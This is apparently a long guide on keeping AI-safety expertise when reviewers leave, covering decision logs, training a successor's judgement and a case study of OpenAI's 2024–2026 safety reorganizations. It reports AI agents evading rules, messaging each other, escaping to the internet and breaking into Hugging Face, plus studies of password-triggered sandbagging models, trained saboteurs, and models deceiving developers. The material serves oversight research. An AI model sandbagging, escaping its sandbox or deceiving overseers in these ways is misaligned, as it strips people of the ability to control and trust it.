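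D may also have reasons to hold back. Being the person everyone consults brings status and some job security, and the physicists Collins studied showed how easily an expert can answer every question and still reveal little. The IAEA lists the expert's willingness to share and the successor's motivation to learn among the things to consider in a retention plan. It makes sense to count these interviews as part of D's job and to do them once a year while relations are good, because D may not want to help after resigning over a dispute.

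### Decision logs

Interviews also come too late for some details, since people forget much of what they know within months, as the JetBrains engineers reported. The IAEA recommends a short briefing right after a job, while the lessons are still fresh, and a decision log serves the same purpose for judgements. It records what the team decided, why, and which options it rejected. Here is an invented entry about a test of whether models could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus:

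| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the 40-question version, not the 200-question one |
| Reason | Our two virologists disagreed on the answers to 90 of the other 160 questions |
| Rejected option | Having an AI model grade the answers; it accepted fluent ones that would fail in a laboratory |
| Disagreement | C thinks 40 questions are too few to catch a rare failure |
| What a bad result looks like | Any answer that a virologist thinks an amateur could use |
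| Reconsider when | We hire a third virologist, or three models in a row give no usable answer |

The line recording the rejected option may be the most valuable. Without it, a sensible successor might notice how long the grading takes and hand it to an AI model, which would make the test faster and cheaper but stop it from working. The engineers who made purer Fogbank had a similar problem, because they had no record that the warhead depended on a flaw in the old process.

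Logging every choice would take up the time of the people who have the least to spare. A reasonable rule is to record a decision if somebody argued against it or if a newcomer would be likely to reverse it. People will also write bland entries if they expect a lawyer or regulator to read them. Leaving out the names of those who disagreed can help a little, but for the most sensitive judgements a team may have to accept an incomplete record and make sure two people remember the reasons.

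### How records fail

Records sometimes go stale while people are still following them. As part of the same refurbishment effort, NNSA tested the B61 bomb against military requirements from the 1960s. According to GAO, the armed forces no longer used the bomb in some of the conditions NNSA was testing. A review in 2001 and 2002 should have caught this, but two years passed before the military told NNSA that it no longer needed the requirement, and another two before anyone changed it. Meanwhile, NNSA ran $11 million over budget developing a new material that it turned out not to need.

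A stale safety record usually refers to a model, tool or colleague that the company no longer has. Asking a newcomer to follow the record without help is a more reliable check than looking for such references. If she has to message the author within the first hour, the record is out of date or was never complete.

A second danger is that nobody reads the record, or that people read it and carry on as before. NNSA's lessons from an earlier warhead program included not assuming that it could make something again just because it had made it before. NNSA did apply one lesson from that program by aiming to open the Fogbank plant early. But in 2000 it had set aside the substitute material because it assumed it could make Fogbank again, and it didn't return to the substitute until production failed in 2007.

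A safety team is probably neglecting its log if people keep asking questions that the log already answers, or spend a meeting on an option the team has already rejected. Another bad sign is a log with no corrections after six months, since people who use a document find mistakes in it. An AI assistant may make a long log easier to search, but it cannot find a reason that nobody wrote down. Making the log part of people's routine work probably helps more, for example by requiring anyone who changes a test to link to the entry that explains it.

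The hardest failure to notice is a test that keeps passing after everyone has forgotten its purpose. A purity check would have rated the new Fogbank above the old. Similarly, models may do well on a safety test for two years because they are safe, because they have learned to recognize the test, or because somebody changed the grading. Team members can't tell which if they can't say what a failing result would look like, or if their only explanation for running the test is that they always do.

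A team can check whether a test still detects faults by running it on something that ought to fail. The Superalignment team had planned to check its tools this way, by deliberately training some misaligned models. A small team can do it with fewer resources by keeping an old model with a known fault and running every test on it twice a year. If the faulty model passes, the team should repair the test or stop counting it as evidence.

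The usual measures of record-keeping would miss all of these failures. The IAEA suggests counting interviews, experience reports and visits to the knowledge website, and gives completing more than 80% of retention plans as a possible mark of success. A team could reach that figure with documents that nobody can use. Collins had a better test in his laser study, which was whether the laser worked. The nearest equivalent for a safety team is to give the successor the records and ten old cases whose outcomes the team already knows, then count how many she gets right without calling D.

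## Training a successor's judgement

D's successor can read in the log that identical refusals may come from a filter, and she will probably remember it. Learning to distrust a result that the log doesn't cover takes much longer, because she has to judge many results and find out which of her judgements were right, and in safety work she often can't find out. If she learns mainly by working beside D, she may pick up D's confidence without D's accuracy, and the team may never have checked how accurate D is.

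### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the work is regular enough to offer dependable cues and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman studied experts' mistakes while Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly.

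Nursing in newborn intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers used cognitive task analysis to identify the cues these nurses relied on, then used those cues in a course for new nurses.

Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they think nobody could do well.

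Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In one story, an early 20th-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and every case seemed to prove him right.

Feeling sure is not much of a guide either. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed his assessments were nearly worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted. People tend to be confident when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive. A safety reviewer could easily make this mistake with six reassuring tests that all share one flaw.

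### How alignment work measures up

Alignment work is only partly predictable. Models from the same company share methods and habits, so some cues carry over from one to the next. But a reviewer who has learned how one model behaves when it recognizes a test may find that the next model behaves differently.

Feedback is the bigger problem. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, score it and try again. But alignment researchers can't safely release a suspect model to see whether it does harm, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about how the model will behave in real use. If they judge too generously, they may learn of the mistake only after the company has released the model.

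Some alignment work does get quick feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about it. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers that test a fix for one alignment failure at a time. In each round, the system trains a model for about 30 minutes and then gets the model's score on safety benchmarks. A person could learn a lot from a few hundred such rounds.

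However, a quick score can mislead, as the physician's tongue test did. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment that used the same measure as the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong research. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in a week, and nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% in five more days. But the gains vanished in production, so anyone who had trained their judgement on that score alone would have learned to prefer the wrong methods.

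It therefore makes sense to ask how soon the truth arrives for each kind of judgement a reviewer makes. This is a rough guess for a typical team:

| Judgement | When the reviewer finds out |
|---|---|
| Does the testing code have a bug? | Hours or days |
| Will the result hold up on a second model? | Days or weeks |
| Will the safeguards survive contact with the public? | Months, and often unclearly |
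| Is the model hiding its abilities or aims? | Perhaps never, or too late |

D may be excellent at the first judgement in the table and no better than a novice at the last. Kahneman and Klein think such patchy expertise is normal. Financial auditors, for example, may handle hard figures well but do much worse with signs of fraud. The danger is that D's record on bugs makes everyone, including D, trust D's instincts about deception.

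D's own decisions also limit what D can learn. When D rejects a report, the team usually drops it, so D rarely finds out if the report was sound. A manager can ask D to describe the last three mistakes D made in each kind of judgement. If D can't think of any, D may be very good, but it's more likely that nobody checked.

### Five steps from watching to deciding

Training can supply some of the feedback that the job doesn't. The times below are estimates for a company that releases a major model every four months:

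1. **Observe.** The successor sits in on about ten reviews while D thinks aloud. This takes about a month.
2. **Rate cases blind.** She reviews each report alone and writes down her verdict, her reasons and the probability that the report is unsound. Only then does she see D's verdict. At five reports a week, 100 reports take about five months.
3. **Argue out the differences.** She and D discuss every disagreement within a day or two, while both still remember the report. This happens alongside the blind rating.
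4. **Decide under supervision.** Her verdict becomes the team's verdict unless D overrules it before it takes effect. Two releases take about eight months.
5. **Decide alone, with later audit.** Somebody else rechecks a sample of her decisions for as long as she holds the post.

The first four steps add up to about 14 months. Kahneman and Klein note that most skills need less practice than the roughly 10,000 hours chess masters need, so 14 months may be enough. The team can save time by using old reports whose outcomes it already knows, because the successor then gets her feedback the same afternoon.

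Nobody seems to have tested this sequence on a safety team. The closest research is on peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before a journal publishes them, and it gives little reason to rely on observation alone. One medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, routinely shows its reviewers what the others wrote about the same paper and what the editor decided. The quality of its reviewers' work still drifted slightly downward over time, according to Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*

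Blind rating is supported by research on anchoring, the tendency to judge in line with the first number or opinion one hears. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. The groups' estimates of the price may then differ by as much as $35,000, and people confidently deny that the question influenced them. A successor who hears D's verdict first will probably move toward it and believe that she reached it herself. An AI assistant's verdict could have the same effect, so she should do without one at this stage.

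The evidence is mixed on whether newcomers improve by arguing out their differences with a mentor. Houry and colleagues randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals* either to the usual written materials or to those plus a mentor from the journal's best 5% of reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, mentor and newcomer reviewed the same paper and were supposed to discuss it. Editors scored the 24 mentored reviewers at 3.5 out of 5 on average and the 22 others at 3.4, which is no real difference. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled this trial with three others, 616 reviewers in all, and found no effect from training, though the results varied a lot between trials.

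The mentoring at *Annals* was limited. The newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over the three reviews, and nobody checked what they talked about. Houry and colleagues suspect that this kind of skill needs detailed, prompt feedback and a quick chance to try again, which journals hardly ever provide.

A more demanding course did somewhat better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin for about 18 weeks. After 12 hours of lectures, the students worked in small groups on four papers that *The BMJ*, a medical journal, was considering. They read each paper alone and noted its problems, then spent three hours refining a joint review with an experienced mentor. Editors scored reviews from after the course an average of 0.36 points higher,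 on a scale of 1 to 5, than reviews from before it, without knowing which were which.

The students' confidence in reviewing rose much more, from 2.5 to 3.9 on another five-point scale. The two scales measure different things, so the gap is weak evidence, but a manager should watch for a similar gap in a successor. The study also had no comparison group and could not show that the students had become as good as the journal's usual reviewers. Still, the course is more encouraging than the *Annals* scheme and more closely resembles the blind rating and argument proposed here.

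D and the successor can make their arguments more useful with a premortem, a method Klein developed. They imagine that the report turned out disastrously wrong, and each takes two minutes to write down why. In Klein's version the leader speaks first, but with only two people the successor should speak first, since D's reasons would anchor hers.

There is less research on supervised decisions, although hospitals have long trained doctors this way. The main evidence on timing comes from leaders of AI safety organizations, who told MATS, a research training program, that three-month projects are often too short to show who is independent and who merely does well under close supervision. Eight months is a better test, provided D doesn't give the successor hints.

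Audits need to continue after D has gone. *Peer Review*, a review of the practice, cites Callaham and Tercier's 2007 finding that no identifiable type of training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. They suggested that journals keep rating their reviewers instead. Houry and colleagues mention a self-study package that made reviewers slightly better at finding errors, but the benefit disappeared within six months. The auditor should sample the reports the successor passed as well as those she flagged, because any flaw she missed will be in a report she passed.

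### Measuring agreement

Suppose D and the successor have each rated the same 100 research reports without seeing the other's verdicts. Each flags 20 as unsound, and 12 reports are on both lists:

| | Successor flags | Successor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| D passes | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The successor and D agree on 12 + 72 = 84 reports, or 84%. A successor who passed every report without reading it would still have agreed with D on 80%.

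Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement goes beyond chance. If two people each flagged a random 20% of reports, they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the kappa of 0.5 between D and the successor is halfway from chance to perfect agreement. With only 100 reports the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. For a safety team, it is more worrying that the successor missed 8 of the 20 reports that D flagged, or 40%.

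Some of the disagreement may come from D's own inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. To check D's consistency, a manager can slip 20 old reports back into D's pile a few months later. If D's kappa with D's own earlier verdicts is only 0.6, the successor's 0.5 is close to the best anyone could expect.

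The table also shows that the training need not take much of D's time. D has to review new reports anyway, and the pair disagree on only 16 of them. Discussing each disagreement for 45 minutes adds 12 hours over five months.

### Agreement with D is not correctness

Experienced reviewers can miss most of the errors in a paper, so perfect agreement with one is a poor goal for a successor. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for *The BMJ*, who found about three or fewer on average. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors added to a paper.

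Suppose that 20 of the 100 reports really are unsound. The kappa of 0.5 fits two very different situations:

| Verdicts | Reports | Unsound, if D is always right | Unsound, if D is often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Only D flags | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Only the successor flags | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 72 | 0 | 2 |

If D is always right, the successor catches only 12 of the 20 unsound reports and needs more training. If D is often wrong in the way the last column shows, D catches 12 and the successor catches 16. Training her to agree with D would then make the team worse. The team could catch 18 by keeping both, even though they often disagree.

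To tell these situations apart, the team needs material with known answers. It can use old reports that later work confirmed or overturned, and sound reports to which a colleague has added a specific flaw, such as a test question that also appears in the training data. The mix should include plenty of sound reports, because a reviewer who objects to everything would pass a test that contained only flawed ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught nearly every planted flaw in a set of statistical analyses, but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct ones.

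Planted flaws can also be easier to find than natural ones, because people tend to plant kinds that are already known. Old reports with real mistakes help correct for this. Catching ten flaws out of ten once shouldn't end the training, because someone who catches only three in four on average still has about a 6% chance of doing so.

Known cases also give a successor practice with problems that rarely occur. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, because hail is rare and gives them fewer chances to learn. Dangerous models are hopefully rare too, so a successor could work for years without meeting one unless somebody builds one for training.

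### Looking for a planted flaw in a model

Researchers have begun to do this with whole models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and a second team work out which were sandbagging (hiding how capable they were during a test) and on which tests. Each team had three or four people. Two of the models underperformed on purpose unless they received a secret password. The other three were harmless, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to mislead the investigators.

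After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and cleared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, writing that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but reversed their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Their final score was two out of five.

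Because the investigators gave probabilities, it is possible to score their confidence too. The Brier score, which forecasters use, averages the squared distance between each probability and the truth:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the model was sandbagging and 0 if it wasn't, and lower scores are better. The investigators scored 0.63 in the first round and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since Taylor and colleagues think they probably exaggerated their probabilities. The rules encouraged this by requiring at least 90% confidence about each sandbagger for a win. The scores also come from one team judging five models, against opponents who were trying hard to fool it.

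Anthropic ran an easier exercise with a much better result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. An AI auditing agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

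The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its records contained clear evidence against the other two, but this was hard to find among thousands of conversations in which all the models behaved somewhat strangely. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most alarming scores. The exercise is good evidence that an experienced person still added a lot to the audit in January 2026.

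The exercise also tested only Bowman, whose success doesn't show whether a deputy at Anthropic could have done the same. A manager planning for succession would want to repeat it with five new models and the deputy working alone. Small teams that can't afford to train their own models can use the ones Taylor and colleagues released from the sandbagging game, as long as the successor tries them before reading the paper.

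### Mentoring programs and the shortage of seniors

A small team without a D of its own may hope to hire someone whom others have trained. The best-known program is MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors from companies, nonprofits and government institutes. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*

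The MATS program is short. Its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year, ran for ten weeks and ended on December 4, 2026. Fellows who show promise can apply to continue for another six to twelve months with a mentor's support, and about 80% of recent applicants got in, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. A fellow who takes the longest extension gets about as much supervised time as the five-step procedure provides, but spends most of it doing research, which is a different skill from judging other people's work.

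MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and about 10% have helped found an organization or research team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review, warns that other programs may not do as well, since MATS is unusually prestigious. An alumnus who works in the field also may not be ready to take over from D.

The field has no shortage of newcomers. The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the field's estimated staff in September 2025, although some fellows may attend more than one program.

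Research leaders say they lack senior people who can supervise. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organizations hire people who need hardly any supervision. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it raises money to train people, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that research by BlueDot, another training organization, confirmed it.

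The bottleneck perpetuates itself, because a team that is too busy to train anyone now will have no new seniors in three years, when D may have left. Each team also has a reason to leave training to other teams, since a successor it trains well may go to a competitor.

Research managers, who look after researchers' progress, are particularly hard to find, but according to the review, they don't have to be great researchers themselves. This suggests that someone else could save D time by choosing the cases, keeping the verdicts hidden, calculating the scores and booking the meetings. D would then only have to review reports and argue about them.

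### Can anyone teach research taste?

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which questions are worth pursuing and which results to believe. The leaders MATS interviewed named taste among the skills they most want, and the program's report calls it perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to cultivate.

In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, argues that research taste can be learned, though it can look like a gift. He breaks it down into intuition, an understanding of the subject and strategic judgement, all of which people can improve with practice, feedback and mentoring. He advises beginners to start with skills that give quick feedback. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, acknowledges that taste is hard to work on directly but offers concrete exercises for it.

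Sceptics about teaching judgement can point to the peer review trials. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach scientists how to review by the time they start. Talent also matters, since many dedicated chess players never become grandmasters. Most people who write about teaching taste have taste themselves and chose their own students, so they may mistake good selection for good teaching.

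Kahneman and Klein narrow the disagreement by observing that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one. Bobby Fischer could see patterns on a chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but they could recognize that he was right once someone led them through it. Much of a safety reviewer's work is recognition, such as seeing that a known flaw has turned up again in a new form. The Berlin students' modest gains suggest that people can learn some of this in a few months. Noticing what a report omits and choosing what the team should study next are more like having a good idea than recognizing one.

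A manager can therefore be fairly optimistic about training someone to check research, but should look for existing signs of research taste in anyone who will set its direction. One easy way is to describe ten small experiments the team is about to run and ask each candidate for the probability that each will work. The results arrive within weeks, and the candidates' Brier scores are a better guide to their taste than how sure they sounded.

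## Safety posts that changed hands, 2024 to 2026

A trained successor helps only if the company gives her the post and keeps its duties intact. OpenAI is a useful case for studying how often that happens, because it has repeatedly changed both its safety posts and the people in them since it closed its Superalignment team in May 2024.

| Post or team | Leader | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
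| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | He gave up the post without an announcement |
| | Apparently vacant | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI hired from outside |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | He moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | She left to co-found Thinking Machines |
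| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | He left as safety and research merged |
| | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | Still in post in late September, after starting as interim head |
| AGI Readiness team | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | He resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Mission Alignment team | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved the team and made him "chief futurist"; he resigned in July |

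Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described some of these duties in court in 2026, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations. The Preparedness team handles the company's safety framework, its published rules on which catastrophic risks to test for and which results should hold a model back.

### Short tenures and an empty chair

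None of the three heads of Preparedness lasted a year. By the estimate given earlier, it takes about 14 months to train someone to judge safety research independently, so none was in the post long enough to learn this on the job. The post was also empty for about ten of the team's first 31 or so months.

When Candela took over in 2024, Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team's daily operations. She had been there almost from the start, according to *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a forum post from the team's early days. Someone in her position could have kept the tests running through a change of leader, even while the post was empty, but it is less clear that a deputy could have told executives that a launch had to wait. OpenAI has not explained who held that authority during the vacancy.

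The safety systems post had a calmer history. Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021, succeeded Weng and held the post for about two years. Jain, who had already led safety teams there, succeeded him. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes her as an interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. By late September, when Ray (2026) quoted her in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, she was simply the head of safety systems.

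Two posts are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. An internal successor already has much of the skill and access, so the company mainly has to give them the authority. Someone hired from a rival has to learn which tests the staff trust and which executives listen, and Scandinaro had about five months to do that.

OpenAI's two other teams ended along with their leaders' posts. Brundage's team had worked on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and he wrote when he left that neither was. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* notes that the same announcement included the news that OpenAI was absorbing his team into others. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams.

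Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. That is plausible, since a research project can move with the person who runs it. Judging whether a whole company is ready for its next model is harder to divide among teams. If the former members of AGI Readiness each work on a different product, they may all do good work without anyone assessing the company as a whole.

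Then came July 2026, when Heidecke and Achiam resigned within days of each other and Scandinaro lost his post. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI, left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Suppose the company had 15 senior safety leaders, each leaving independently at its estimated rate of 18% a year:

monthly chance of leaving = 1 − 0.82^(1/12) = 1.6%

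The chance that three or more of the 15 would leave in a given month is then only about 0.2%. The resignations of Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal therefore probably shared a cause, and the reorganization is the obvious candidate. It may not explain all three, because Achiam had lost his team in February and may have been preparing to leave since then.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to TNW, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

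In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original story. It reported that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

Both sides accept that senior people now lead the work subject by subject, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro has moved. Only OpenAI has described the reporting line to Jain, but nobody has contradicted it. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. If the subject leaders were already running their parts of Preparedness under Scandinaro, then OpenAI removed one manager and "disbanded" is the wrong word. If they sit in separate teams and have other jobs to do, "disbanded" is a fair description regardless of what the organization chart calls them.

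Outsiders could settle most of this if they knew whether a single group still meets to combine the findings on all three subjects, and who, if anyone, succeeded Scandinaro. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either, and its statement named no new head of Preparedness.

Combining the findings matters because a model can be dangerous even when no single finding is alarming. For example, the cyber lead might find that a model can break out of weakly protected systems, while the self-improvement lead finds that it can run research projects for days without help. Each result might fall below its own threshold, but together they would mean that the model could escape and keep working on itself.

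If Jain is the only person who sees all three sets of results, a coverage table would show only her name beside that function. OpenAI would then have a function that depends on one person, who had held her post for only a few weeks, in place of a team that could carry on without its leader.

Scandinaro's case also shows that a company can lose part of a post even when the person who held it stays. He still works at the company, on what TNW calls a narrower and probably harder problem. The company can still draw on his skill, but he is no longer responsible for the overall picture.

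### What OpenAI still managed to stop

A safety organization that had lost its capacity would be expected to let the next models through. OpenAI instead held back two within two months. The order of events is important here, because the Hugging Face breach and the reorganization overlapped:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An AI agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on an OpenAI server |
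| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity crashes the server |
| July 11 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| End of July | OpenAI reorganizes Preparedness |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it is slowing the release of Astra, its next model |
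| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

In August, OpenAI could not rule out through testing that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's framework, a model with such capabilities may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

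OpenAI released the model 27 days later, first to a limited set of organizations. It kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The slowdown was short, but it seems to have changed what OpenAI released and to whom.

In September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that these evaluations measured whether the model stayed within the work it had permission to do and whether it reported its own actions honestly.

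OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that oversight capacity survived somewhere. Researchers had the skill and access to find the problem, and somebody with authority acted on what they found. The decision also did the company some harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit, but also thinks no private company should be making such decisions.

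Neither decision shows that the new arrangement can assess a catastrophic risk from start to finish. The August slowdown concerned dangerous capabilities, which was Preparedness's subject, but OpenAI may have begun the testing before the reorganization. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganization, but it did so because of alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, not how much damage it could do.

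### The breach that somebody noticed

The main evidence on the other side is the Hugging Face breach, which TNW reported ran for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more exact dates, which are worse in one respect because somebody noticed about two weeks after the first message.

The agents were supposed to work alone and, in many cases, without internet access. In late May a team saw them breaking both rules. But the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They closed some of the security holes, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. Within a week, agents had found another way out and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came eight days later.

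OpenAI noticed the problem in May but did not act on its wider implications until July. The delay did not depend on anyone resigning. The people who had seen the problem could not stop the tests themselves, and the information did not reach those who could.

The breach happened before Preparedness was split, so the split cannot have caused it. If anything, these dates count against the old structure. In May, OpenAI still had a team that was supposed to track catastrophic risk as a whole, yet the information was not put together. This does not prove that Preparedness failed, since OpenAI has not identified the team that saw the agents, and monitoring the company's own test servers may have been someone else's job.

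There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI applied its own rules to the model behind the breach. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the model had outsmarted its creators and attacked another company. Another expert thought the wording was debatable, because the critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones in the breach might not have been severe enough. OpenAI gave its first critical rating to a different model, Astra, in September. The rules did not settle the earlier case, so somebody had to use judgement, and outsiders don't know who.

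On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests in which its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it rejected GPT-6.1 for exceeding its permissions. OpenAI may have tightened its standards in between, GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have missed something in GPT-6 Astra.

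### What the timing proves

The August slowdown came within about two weeks of the reorganization. TNW said this sequence does not show a connection. The slowdown does rule out the most extreme claim, that OpenAI could no longer hold back a model once Preparedness had lost its leader or broken up, because someone there still did.

Two months of sensible decisions are weak evidence that decisions will stay sensible after the Preparedness researchers have moved on and somebody has to redesign the tests. Many of the same researchers were presumably still there in August, using tests they had built under the old arrangement. A decline could take years to show, as with scientists whose coauthor has died.

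OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just had to admit that its models had attacked another company, it was preparing to go public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. After the breach, it paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Almost any executive would listen to the safety staff in such a month. A borderline result in a quiet year, with a competitor about to launch, would better test the staff's authority.

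In August, TNW proposed its own test, asking whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. The result in September was mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, but OpenAI confirmed it the same day and Jain explained the reasons under her own name. That was an improvement on August, when nobody knew who had made the decision, although Jain may not have made the September decision herself.

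### Should safety staff work inside research?

Mark Chen explained the July merger in a staff memo and a statement, which Zeff reported for Wired. Chen said faster releases had made safety work harder to coordinate, and he wanted that work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave the Financial Times a similar defense of the reorganization of Preparedness. He said he wanted more robust safeguards and closer integration of research, safety, security and development.

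The Hugging Face breach is evidence for having safety staff work beside researchers during training. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a team that examined models only before launch would have had no reason to look at it. Someone working with the researchers during training would have had a much better chance of noticing the problem. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

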